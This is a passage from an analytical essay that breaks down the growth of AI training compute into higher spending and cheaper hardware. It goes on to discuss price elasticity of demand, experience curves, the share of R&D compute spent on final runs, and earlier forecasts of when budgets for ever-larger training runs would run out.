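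The growth in compute that spending does not explain must have come from more operations per dollar. For the dashboard's figures, that remainder is 5 ÷ 3.5, or 1.43-fold a year, which is close to the improvement in chip prices. For the other pair of figures, it is 4.2 ÷ 2.4, or 1.75-fold a year, and none of the price series for AI chips has improved that fast for long. Cottier and colleagues assumed a 1.38-fold yearly improvement when calculating depreciation. Over eight years, the difference between that rate and 1.75-fold would compound to a factor of nearly seven.

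Lower precision could explain much of this, because the 1.38-fold rate covers only 32-bit arithmetic. In Cottier and colleagues' price data, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,699 and its A100 of 2020 cost $15,000. The P100 performed 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the A100 performed 312 trillion, so operations per dollar rose about sixfold in four years, or 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that lower-precision formats reduced the power needed for a given amount of training compute eightfold over ten years. If this is the main explanation, the 61% share is about right, and cheaper computing contributed more than the 32-bit price series suggest.

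The estimated costs of Google's chips have the opposite effect, lowering spending's estimated share of the growth. Google pays no retail margin on its TPUs, so its models appear cheaper for their compute than models trained on Nvidia's GPUs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 for three quarters of the estimated cost. As Google's models became more prominent among the largest, the average cost per operation would have fallen even if no chip had become cheaper. Using the 3.0-fold cost growth rate for models trained without TPUs raises spending's share to 77%, although the compute trend still includes Google's models.

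The two growth rates also cover different models and years. The 4.2-fold compute trend starts in 2018 and leaves out the two largest AlphaGo models, whereas the cost data start in late 2015 and Epoch AI's list of costs includes both models. Using the 3.3-fold compute trend, which includes these models, with the 2.4-fold growth in cost gives a spending share of 73%.

Each of these explanations alone could account for most of the gap, so they probably overlap, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. The table avoids the mismatch between samples by comparing cost and compute for the same models. It gives Epoch AI's estimates for four models, none of which used Google's chips. The earliest is Google's 2016 translation system, which ran on Nvidia GPUs.

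| Models compared | Compute | Amortised cost | Operations per dollar, annual growth | Log share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system (2016) to Grok 4 (2025) | 76,000× | 2,500× | 1.47× | 70% |
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | 68× | 20× | 1.55× | 71% |
| GPT-4 (2023) to Grok 4 (2025) | 24× | 12.5× | 1.32× | 80% |

These are only individual runs, and Epoch AI rounds most costs to one significant figure. For GPT-3 to GPT-4, rounding could move the share to between about 63% and 81%. Some other entries on the list also make poor comparisons. Google's FLAN 137B appears to have used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for $200,000, ten times as many operations per dollar as Grok 4 four years later, but the listed cost may cover only the last stage of its training.

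Still, all three comparisons put spending's share at 70% or more, and their growth in operations per dollar is much closer to the chip-price series than the 1.75-fold figure is. Amortised spending probably accounts for about three quarters of the growth, and 61% looks somewhat low. This agrees with Epoch AI's statement that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending.

### Separating larger purchases from longer runs

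The calculation must start with the purchase cost to separate larger purchases from longer runs. That cost grew 2.5-fold a year in Cottier and colleagues' data. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year (interval 1.25 to 1.47). Run length grew 1.2-fold a year across all notable models and 1.4-fold among the largest language models.

| Component | Growth factor | Log share if runs lengthen 1.2× | Log share if runs lengthen 1.4× |
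|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchases | 2.5 | 66% | 59% |
| Run length | 1.2 or 1.4 | 13% | 22% |
| Price-performance | 1.35 | 21% | 19% |
| Total growth in compute | | 4.05× | 4.7× |

Larger purchases account for roughly 60–65% of the growth in compute, longer runs for 13–22% and cheaper computing for about 20%. Combined, the three components come close to the measured growth of four- to fivefold a year, which is mildly reassuring because they were estimated separately.

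The agreement could also be partly luck, since the components cover different periods. Purchase costs cover late 2015 to 2023, while the 1.2-fold growth in run length is measured from 2010 and the 1.4-fold growth from 2020. Replacing 1.35-fold with the 1.49-fold improvement in the average AI chip since 2023, while keeping the 1.4-fold growth in run length, lowers the purchase share to 55% and raises total growth to 5.2-fold.

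The purchase figure also fits poorly with the growth in run length. If runs are getting longer, each one uses up a larger share of its hardware's value, so amortised costs should grow faster than purchase costs. But in Cottier and colleagues' results, amortised costs grew slightly more slowly. Dividing their 2.4-fold annual growth by the 1.2-fold growth in run length implies that purchase costs grew only twofold a year. The researchers attribute the difference to the two calculations covering different sets of models.

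Chip counts support the lower estimate. According to Epoch AI, the number of chips in frontier runs grew 1.69-fold a year from 2018. The price of Nvidia's leading chip rose about 1.2-fold a year after inflation between the P100 and the GB300. Together, these rates imply that purchase costs doubled each year, which accounts for only about half of the 4.2-fold growth in compute. The share due to hardware purchases is therefore hard to estimate more precisely than "half to two thirds". Spending's share is higher on the amortised basis mainly because that basis also counts longer runs as spending.

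### What a fixed budget would have bought

Training compute grew about a billionfold between AlexNet and Grok 4. If price-performance had improved 1.35-fold a year over those 12.8 years, a fixed budget would have bought only about 50 times as much compute by the end. At 1.49-fold a year, it would have bought about 165 times as much.

AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards cost $499 each at launch. Without the rest of the computer, the pair came to almost exactly the $1,000 that Moravec and Kurzweil had chosen for their forecasts. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the cards lost at most $5 in value during the training run.

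A laboratory with that budget in 2025 could have performed about 2 × 10^19 operations in five or six days of training if price-performance had improved at the slower rate. Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that Baidu published in 2015, used about that much compute. OpenAI estimated the total at 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP from chip time and 2.6 × 10^19 by counting operations. A direct comparison of chips gives the same result, since the average AI chip sold in late 2025 performed about 55 times as many operations per dollar as a GTX 580. Even at the faster rate, the laboratory would have fallen short of the 10^20 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for Inception v3, a Google image-recognition network from December 2015.

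Running the same hardware for longer would have added a good deal of compute. A nine-month run, about the longest that makes economic sense, is 50 times as long as AlexNet's. Combined with better chips, a run of that length would have provided 1 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Grok 4 used more than 100,000 times that much compute.

These comparisons cover only compute. Algorithms have also improved, so the laboratory could train a better speech recogniser than Deep Speech 2 with the same number of operations. Epoch AI estimates this improvement at about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. The calculation also assumes that chips would have improved as quickly if nobody had increased their budget, which may not be true.

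### Staff, experiments and unreleased models

The cost of a final training run excludes the pay of the people who prepare it. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the cost, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for 2–6%.

The estimates of staff costs are rough. The researchers counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model, and applied a median annual cost of $330,000 for a full-time employee. Gemini's paper named 941 people, many of whom probably did very little. But staff costs seem to have risen along with computing costs. The number of contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, while the hardware cost of development, including experiments,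 rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff took up a similar share of both budgets.

The compute used for experiments is harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, based mostly on a few open projects. The developers of OPT-175B estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and smaller versions of BLOOM used about 63% of that project's compute.

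Company accounts now suggest that final runs are a much smaller part of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, separate from $1.8 billion for serving its models to users. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for three to five and a half months. Using the midpoints of those ranges and a price of about $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost roughly $400 million.

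One company in one year could be an exception, and the spending figures came from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their computing costs before going public.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
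|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its estimated share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than the table shows.

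Total research computing therefore cost between 4 and 10 times as much as the final runs at these companies, more than the highest multiple Cottier and colleagues considered likely. The two measures are not quite equivalent, because company totals include exploratory work and unreleased models as well as the development of any particular model. The totals also measure spending rather than operations, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in operations performed is probably smaller.

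Spending on final runs and on research as a whole can move in opposite directions, so final runs are a good guide to how fast research spending grew only if the ratio between the two stayed constant. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Spending on computing for all purposes, including serving users, has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

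## Cause and effect between cheaper computing and higher spending

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute on a log scale, and cheaper computing for roughly the rest. These shares don't show what caused the growth. If developers raised their budgets only because each dollar bought more computing, then cheaper computing caused all of the growth, including the share attributed to spending. Conversely, if the money flowing into AI made chips improve faster, then spending caused some of the gain attributed to cheaper computing.

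### How cheap computing could attract money

AlexNet is a good example of how low prices can lead to large budgets. It was trained on two gaming cards that cost $500 each. At the long-run rate of tenfold more computing per dollar every four years, the same speed would have cost roughly $300,000 a decade earlier, which a university group might not have been able to raise for an unproven idea. The low price let the researchers try it without persuading anyone to pay for a large machine, and their success gave much richer organisations a reason to spend.

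Falling prices also kept larger budgets worthwhile. Chip performance per dollar rose somewhere between 50- and 165-fold from AlexNet to Grok 4. Without that improvement, the $500 million Grok 4 run would have cost $25 billion to $80 billion, and it is hard to imagine xAI paying that much. This shows that Grok 4 needed both cheap chips and a large budget, but it doesn't show that cheap chips led to the large budget.

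Sutton (2019), a reinforcement-learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He said the ultimate reason was the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". In chess and Go, programs that relied on massive search defeated ones that encoded human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought researchers kept relying on human knowledge because they worked as if the available computation were fixed, although far more would become available soon after a typical project ended.

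The amount of computing available to researchers depends on their budgets as well as on hardware price-performance. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a researcher with constant funding gets 2.7 times as much computing after three years. At the 4.5-fold annual growth of the largest training runs, the increase is about 90-fold. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" attributes the growth in computation to its falling cost and does not separate out the effect of larger budgets, although some of its examples had unusually rich sponsors, such as IBM for Deep Blue. This explanation is probably right for most of the 70 years he discusses, since training compute grew about as fast as hardware improved until 2012, but it fits the period since then much less well. His advice about methods holds whether the extra computation comes from cheaper chips or larger budgets.

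### How strongly buyers would have to respond

Economists describe buyers' response to price with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant, ε, then

**quantity = A × price^(−ε)**

where A stands for everything else that affects demand. Spending is price times quantity, or A × price^(1 − ε). If a dollar buys h times as much computing each year, spending grows by a factor of

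**g = h^(ε − 1)**

Rearranging gives the elasticity needed for price alone to explain a given growth in spending:

**ε = 1 + ln g ÷ ln h**

At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same amount whatever the price. They spend more as prices fall only if the elasticity is above 1. The table applies the formula to the range of estimates for training costs and price-performance.

| Annual gain in price-performance | Elasticity needed for 2.4× spending growth | Elasticity needed for 3.5× spending growth |
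|---|---|---|
| 1.35× | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.5× | 3.2 | 4.1 |

For falling prices to have caused all the growth in training compute, the price elasticity of demand must equal the inverse of cheaper computing's share of that growth, measured in logs. If the share is a quarter, the elasticity must be 4. Any split between spending and cheaper computing is therefore compatible with price having caused all the growth, if buyers respond strongly enough.

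Elasticities of 3 to 5 look too high for price alone to explain, partly because buyers did not respond this strongly to falling prices before 2012. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar grew about 1.78-fold a year over the quarter century to 2015. With an elasticity of 3.2, training compute would have grown more than sixfold a year. OpenAI's record, which is sparse for those decades, shows growth of only about 1.4-fold a year up to 2012. During Moravec's "big freeze", budgets per machine shrank as prices fell.

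The timing of recent chip sales also does not fit the idea that cheaper computing drove the rise in spending. From early 2023 to mid-2024, spending on AI chips rose sevenfold while performance per dollar barely changed, so the price elasticity of demand would have to be above 30 for price to explain the increase. From then until the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold and spending 2.2-fold, which would require an elasticity of only 1.9. Buyers may respond to prices with a delay or order early because they expect better chips, but either seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

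The history of computing in general is a similar reason for caution. Epoch AI's essay *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computing kept getting cheaper. The essay suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, since a second smartphone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time.

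### What studies of AI demand have found

The most direct estimate of elasticity comes from the market for running finished models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. It compares how many tokens each company processed when its price changed relative to its competitors' prices for that model on the same day. This controls for the model's quality, which would otherwise bias the result because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. The preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

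The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because a customer who switches to a cheaper seller adds to that seller's volume but not to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that price cuts were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They did not rule out a larger effect over several years, since firms need time to find uses for the models.

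People who claim a stronger response often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported estimates by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. If price were the only cause, this would imply an elasticity of about 2.5. But Bain's analysts also pointed to companies upgrading to better models and to software agents using more tokens per request, so customers were not buying the same product at a lower price.

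The two causes are difficult to separate because cheap tokens may be what makes agents practical. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats this as a shift in the demand curve, in which lower prices lead firms to adopt more complex systems that use more computing for each task. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, an elasticity of demand for AI computing between 0.2 and 0.7, citing studies of other internet services. At those values, spending would fall as computing got cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with the boom unless something other than price has driven it.

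None of these studies measures demand for training. Developers buy computing to improve model performance, and better algorithms reduce the cost of a given level of performance much faster than better chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach that level falls about threefold a year. Combined with hardware gains, this makes the same performance 4 to 4.5 times cheaper each year. If budgets respond to this combined price, a demand elasticity of 1.6 to 1.9 would be enough to explain 2.4- to 3.5-fold growth in spending.

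This is the most plausible version of the price explanation, but chips are not the main factor in it. On a log scale, hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the combined fall in price, and algorithms account for the rest. The boom probably produced some of that algorithmic progress, since developers spend heavily on research and experiments.

Cheap hardware explains the 2026 rental market even less well. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) shows that the rental price of H100 chips recovered while token prices fell, and tentatively interprets this as a Jevons effect, in which cheaper tokens raised demand for chips. Falling chip prices cannot have raised that demand, since chips had become more expensive to rent.

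### Predictable returns, paying customers and rivals

Scaling laws offer a different explanation for the higher budgets. A laboratory that can predict roughly how much a model will improve with ten times the compute risks less when it pays for a larger run. Making models larger had also worked well in the past, and Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to it. This explanation fits the low spending before 2012 better, because few people then had good reason to expect a much better program from more computing.

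Cheaper computing could even slow the growth in spending if developers aim for steady improvement. To get 4.5 times as much compute each year, they must increase their budgets 3.3-fold if price-performance improves 1.35-fold, but only threefold if it improves 1.5-fold. Chip sales are broadly consistent with this. The computing power sold per quarter grew about fivefold a year until mid-2024 and threefold a year afterwards, while growth in spending fell much more sharply, from 4.8-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Two periods are not much evidence, and shortages also limited what buyers could get, but the pattern suggests that developers may use better chips partly as a substitute for higher spending.

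Commercial success best explains the most recent growth in spending. ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That sales growth came before the large gains in performance per dollar. Companies can also raise money against revenue they expect but have not yet received. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt supported a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

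ChatGPT's commercial success cannot explain the first decade of growth. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, on a cluster worth an estimated $800 million, about three months before it released ChatGPT. The company's backers must have been funding results they expected rather than an existing business of that size. Scaling laws probably mattered more at this stage, and commercial success then allowed the growth to continue.

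Competition gives developers a reason to match their rivals' budgets, even if all of them would prefer to spend less. A developer that skipped a generation of models could lose most of its customers within months. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of the market, yet none of them had existed in February. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI had each led the market at some point that year. Some developers will pay a great deal for scarce capacity. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI notes is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025.

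### One training run, many users

These budgets make economic sense because a developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A $1 billion training run, twice the estimate for Grok 4, would cost 83 cents per user. Including experiments and unreleased models brings the total to 4 to 10 times the cost of the final run, or about $3 to $8 per user. These figures exclude the cost of answering users' questions.

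Moravec expected no such spending because he assumed each machine would do only one person's work, but a trained model can serve many users. If OpenAI could collect even his limit of $1,000 from each of its users, it would have $1.2 trillion to spend on training. Few people would pay that much for a chatbot, but a billion-dollar training run would need less than $1 from each user.

A simple model shows why the number of users can matter more than the price of computing. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute raises what each user will pay over the model's lifetime by v dollars. With N users and a training budget F, the revenue that depends on training is

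**N × v × log₁₀(F × operations per dollar)**

The developer should keep raising the budget until the last dollar spent brings in exactly one dollar. That happens when

**F = N × v ÷ 2.3**

With 1.2 billion users, a budget of $1 billion is justified if v is about $1.90. The most profitable budget does not depend on operations per dollar, so cheaper computing gives the developer a better model for the same money, and the elasticity is exactly 1. Doubling the number of users doubles the budget.

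The real relationship between compute and revenue is surely more complicated. Cheaper computing also lowers the cost of running a model, which helps a developer reach a billion people. Price therefore still affects training budgets through the size of the market. A large market also helps companies get chips for training. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network computing already went to running models rather than training them, so companies could repurpose some of the chips used to run models or afford to buy much larger fleets.

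Developers with few customers are at a disadvantage for the same reason. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that up-front development costs are so high that developers will struggle to break even without wide deployment. The ability to copy a trained model therefore explains why a few companies can justify enormous training runs, but it doesn't guarantee that those runs will be profitable.

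### Whether output makes technology cheaper

The feedback claim also needs the opposite effect, in which higher spending makes computing cheaper. Economists have a long-standing version of this idea in Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. Its rival is a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady rate over time however much anyone produces:

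**Wright: cost = B × (total output so far)^(−w)**

**Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)**

Here B, w and m are constants for each technology, and t is time. If the AI boom raised the growth rate of chip output, we would expect prices to fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these and other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They fitted each formula to the data up to a certain year, used it to predict later costs, and repeated this with different cutoff years. Wright's law gave the best predictions, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two formulas usually erred in the same direction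 and by similar amounts.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform so similarly because output usually grows exponentially. If total output is proportional to e^(rt), Wright's formula becomes a constant times e^(−wrt). This is Moore's law with m = wr, so no amount of data from a period of steady growth can distinguish the two. Nagy and colleagues pointed out that the test requires technologies whose output does not grow at a steady rate, and that their database had too few of them. Even if Wright's law clearly performed better, there would be some doubt about whether higher output lowers prices, since people also buy more of something because it has become cheaper.

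### The growing effort behind chip progress

Research spending provides a more direct test. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year over that period. In the 2017 working paper, they added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could employ.

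The estimated increase depends on which research is counted. It is eightfold when counting only the share of each firm's research budget attributed to semiconductors based on its patents, and 26-fold under a broader definition. Missing firms in the early years could make the increase look too large, though the researchers tried to include companies that have since disappeared. The study also measures transistor density rather than the price of computing, so it is only indirect evidence about price-performance.

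Still, the result supports part of the feedback claim, because progress did depend on money. At recent levels of research productivity, a research effort the size of 1971's would increase chip density by only about 2% a year. Some of the growth credited to cheaper computing is therefore an effect of spending. However, most of that spending came from the wider chip industry long before AI developers were important customers, which undermines another part of the claim.

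But the industry had to keep increasing its research effort just to maintain the same rate of growth in chip density. In Kurzweil's second model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources people put into computing. If research effort is a fair measure of those resources, an 18-fold increase should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

### Whether the AI boom has sped up the fall in prices

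The AI boom is the kind of sudden increase in output that Nagy and colleagues did not have in their data. It may have sped up the growth of performance per dollar, but Epoch AI's estimates are inconclusive. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66), compared with its older estimate of 1.35-fold (1.25 to 1.47). The intervals overlap, and the two series measure performance differently.

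Comparing chips on a more similar basis removes the apparent acceleration. From Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its A100 in 2020, 16-bit operations per dollar rose about sixfold, or 1.6-fold a year. From the P100 to the GB300 of 2025, they rose about 37-fold after inflation. This implies roughly another sixfold gain from 2020 to 2025, or just over 1.4-fold a year. Three chips give only a crude trend, and the first figure isn't adjusted for the small amount of inflation in that period, but there is no sign that progress sped up as spending rose.

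The predictions of Kurzweil's second model depend heavily on which spending it includes. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold from early 2023 to late 2025. If the model included only that spending, it would predict that the growth rate also rose 16-fold, turning a 1.35-fold annual improvement into a more than 100-fold one, which is far more than actually occurred.

Kurzweil was writing about all computing, though, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he estimated the resources available for it at about a trillion dollars a year. The increase in AI chip sales is only about 22% of that total. With this smaller increase, the model would predict that a 1.35-fold annual improvement had risen to about 1.44-fold by the end of 2025. That is well within the interval for the measured rate, but such a small change would be nearly impossible to detect. The data rule out a strong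 feedback from AI spending, but not a weak one.

The test may also have come too early. Chips take years to design, so work on many of those sold in 2024 and 2025 probably began before the surge in spending. Counting operations may also miss some progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 analysis in which capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

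### How demand keeps prices up

In the short run, more spending tends to make computing more expensive. Chip and memory makers cannot expand quickly, so buyers bid up the price. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this effect. Someone buying a few chips pays about the same for each, but if the whole world tries to expand rapidly, each additional unit of computing costs more than the last.

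The 2026 rise in rental prices fits this pattern, and in May Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause of the rise. Memory is probably part of the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, made up 63% of chip component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

Strong demand also lets Nvidia charge well above its costs. The company can keep part of the benefit of a faster chip by raising the price, so engineering may have improved faster than the price series indicate. High profits could later improve price-performance by paying for research and attracting competitors, which would be a slower and less direct form of the feedback that Kurzweil described.

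There are early signs of competition for Nvidia. Google and its chip partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs directly to outside customers, according to Epoch AI, and Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If competition forces Nvidia to accept lower margins, buyers will get more computing per dollar even without faster technical progress. A later acceleration in price-performance would then be an effect of the spending boom, but not necessarily evidence that spending had sped up chip improvement.

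## Forecasts that the money would run out

A budget that triples every year soon exceeds what any company, and then any country, can spend. Since 2018, several researchers have tried to calculate when the money for larger training runs would run out. Their forecasts can be used to test whether growth driven by spending has to be brief, and the dates predicted in the earliest ones have already passed.

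### Carey's calculation

Carey published one of the first in July 2018, two months after OpenAI reported that training compute was growing about tenfold a year. The method needs only the cost of the largest run, the growth rate of that cost and the most that anyone would pay:

**years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ current cost)**

Carey started from a rough figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had put the cost of the hardware at up to $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Google's public cloud prices implied $35 million for the final run alone. Carey cut that to about $3 million, guessing that Google's own costs were a tenth of what it charged customers.

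Training compute was growing tenfold in just under a year, while computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey's formula contains a small error, and correcting it would make the limits arrive three to six months earlier.

Carey set the limit for private companies at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and projected that costs would reach it in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. For the US government, Carey set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Costs would reach that limit in 5 to 6 years.

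Costs grow so fast that a spending limit ten times higher would extend the trend by little more than a year. Even if new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend would last only three or four years longer. Carey therefore estimated that it could last ten years at most, and noted that it could stop much sooner if AI research proved less useful than investors hoped.

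OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a congressional committee the opposite: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years." Carey, who expected private companies to have dropped out by then, called this prediction bold. Five more years at that pace would have produced a training run of at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023, about a thousand times the compute of GPT-4.

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 response, accepted Carey's argument and gave companies about two and a half more years. It argued that even this was probably too long, because extra money for AI would have to come out of other research. A footnote added that this could be wrong if companies kept raising their total research budgets, as Amazon and Google were then doing.

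### The first trend ended while it was still cheap

Tenfold growth stopped long before anyone reached Carey's limits. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov noticed that growth had nearly stopped after AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, about the same as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and less than a thousandth of Carey's private limit.

A shortage of money in Carey's sense therefore can't explain the stall. Developers may have lacked a good enough reason to spend more, since OpenAI didn't publish its scaling laws for language models until 2020. Lyzhov calculated that returning to the old trend would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion. About a year and a half later, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which used 68 times GPT-3's compute.

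In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, extrapolated the old trend to show that it could not continue. At Google's public prices, a training run that kept to the trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. With costs doubling every 3.4 months, the price of a run would then have passed the costs of some famous projects in quick succession.

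| Comparison | Cost | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | About $26 trillion | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser's figure for the Apollo programme, 2.2% of GDP a year, looks too high. The figures Carey cites for NASA's whole budget at its 1966 peak come to about 0.55%. At this growth rate, the fourfold difference moves the forecast date by only seven months.

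Cheaper computing would not have made the money last much longer either. If the price of computing halved every four years, the cost of a run would overtake GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it halved every two years, the cost would overtake GDP in May 2027. Each halving of the price offsets only one doubling of compute, and under the old trend compute doubled every 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser expected chips to run short even sooner. They estimated that by December 2025, training a single model on the trend would require every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They also thought moving data between thousands of processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They suspected the slowdown had already begun, and predicted growth would "slow rather than end abruptly".

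That was right, and their estimates for particular models have held up well too. They guessed that GPT-4 would have a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 and would need about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice the current estimate. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and would cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within the means of a nation-state. Three and a half years later, xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with slightly more compute at an estimated cost of $500 million.

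Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to depend less on compute and more on better algorithms and chips, so they advised policymakers to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals. Better algorithms did matter a great deal, but developers also kept increasing compute, and Grok 4 used well over a thousand times as much as GPT-3.

### Why slower growth lasted

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year for far longer than it could have grown tenfold a year. Training costs have grown an estimated 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, so they take 1.8 to 2.6 years to rise tenfold. If costs had followed Carey's trend, the largest training run would have cost as much as Grok 4's by the end of 2020. Applying the same method to Grok 4's estimated cost puts both limits several years later.

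| Spending limit | Carey's forecast | Forecast from Grok 4 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 | 2028 to 2029 |
| $200 billion | 2023 to 2024 | 2030 to 2032 |

These new dates use amortised cost. Developers have already passed the private limit of $20 billion if the measure is a cluster's purchase price, which is much higher. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. But a large technology company can now invest more than $20 billion in a year, so neither measure gives a firm date.

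Carey also asked how much computing the old trend would deliver before the money ran out. One milestone was the computing needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Using the median of Carey's brain estimates, this is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would have reached by 2022 at a cost of roughly $3 billion to $11 billion. Grok 4 came close in 2025 for $500 million, although that figure, unlike Carey's, excludes experiments.

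### What companies spend now

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That quarterly bill is half of what Carey thought a private company could spend on one experiment. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and Brockman has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Only a small part of this spending pays for final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs of released models accounted for about 7% of all computing costs. If the same share applied to Anthropic's current spending rate of almost $40 billion a year, all its final runs would cost just under $3 billion a year. The true share could easily be lower, since serving customers has become a much bigger business.

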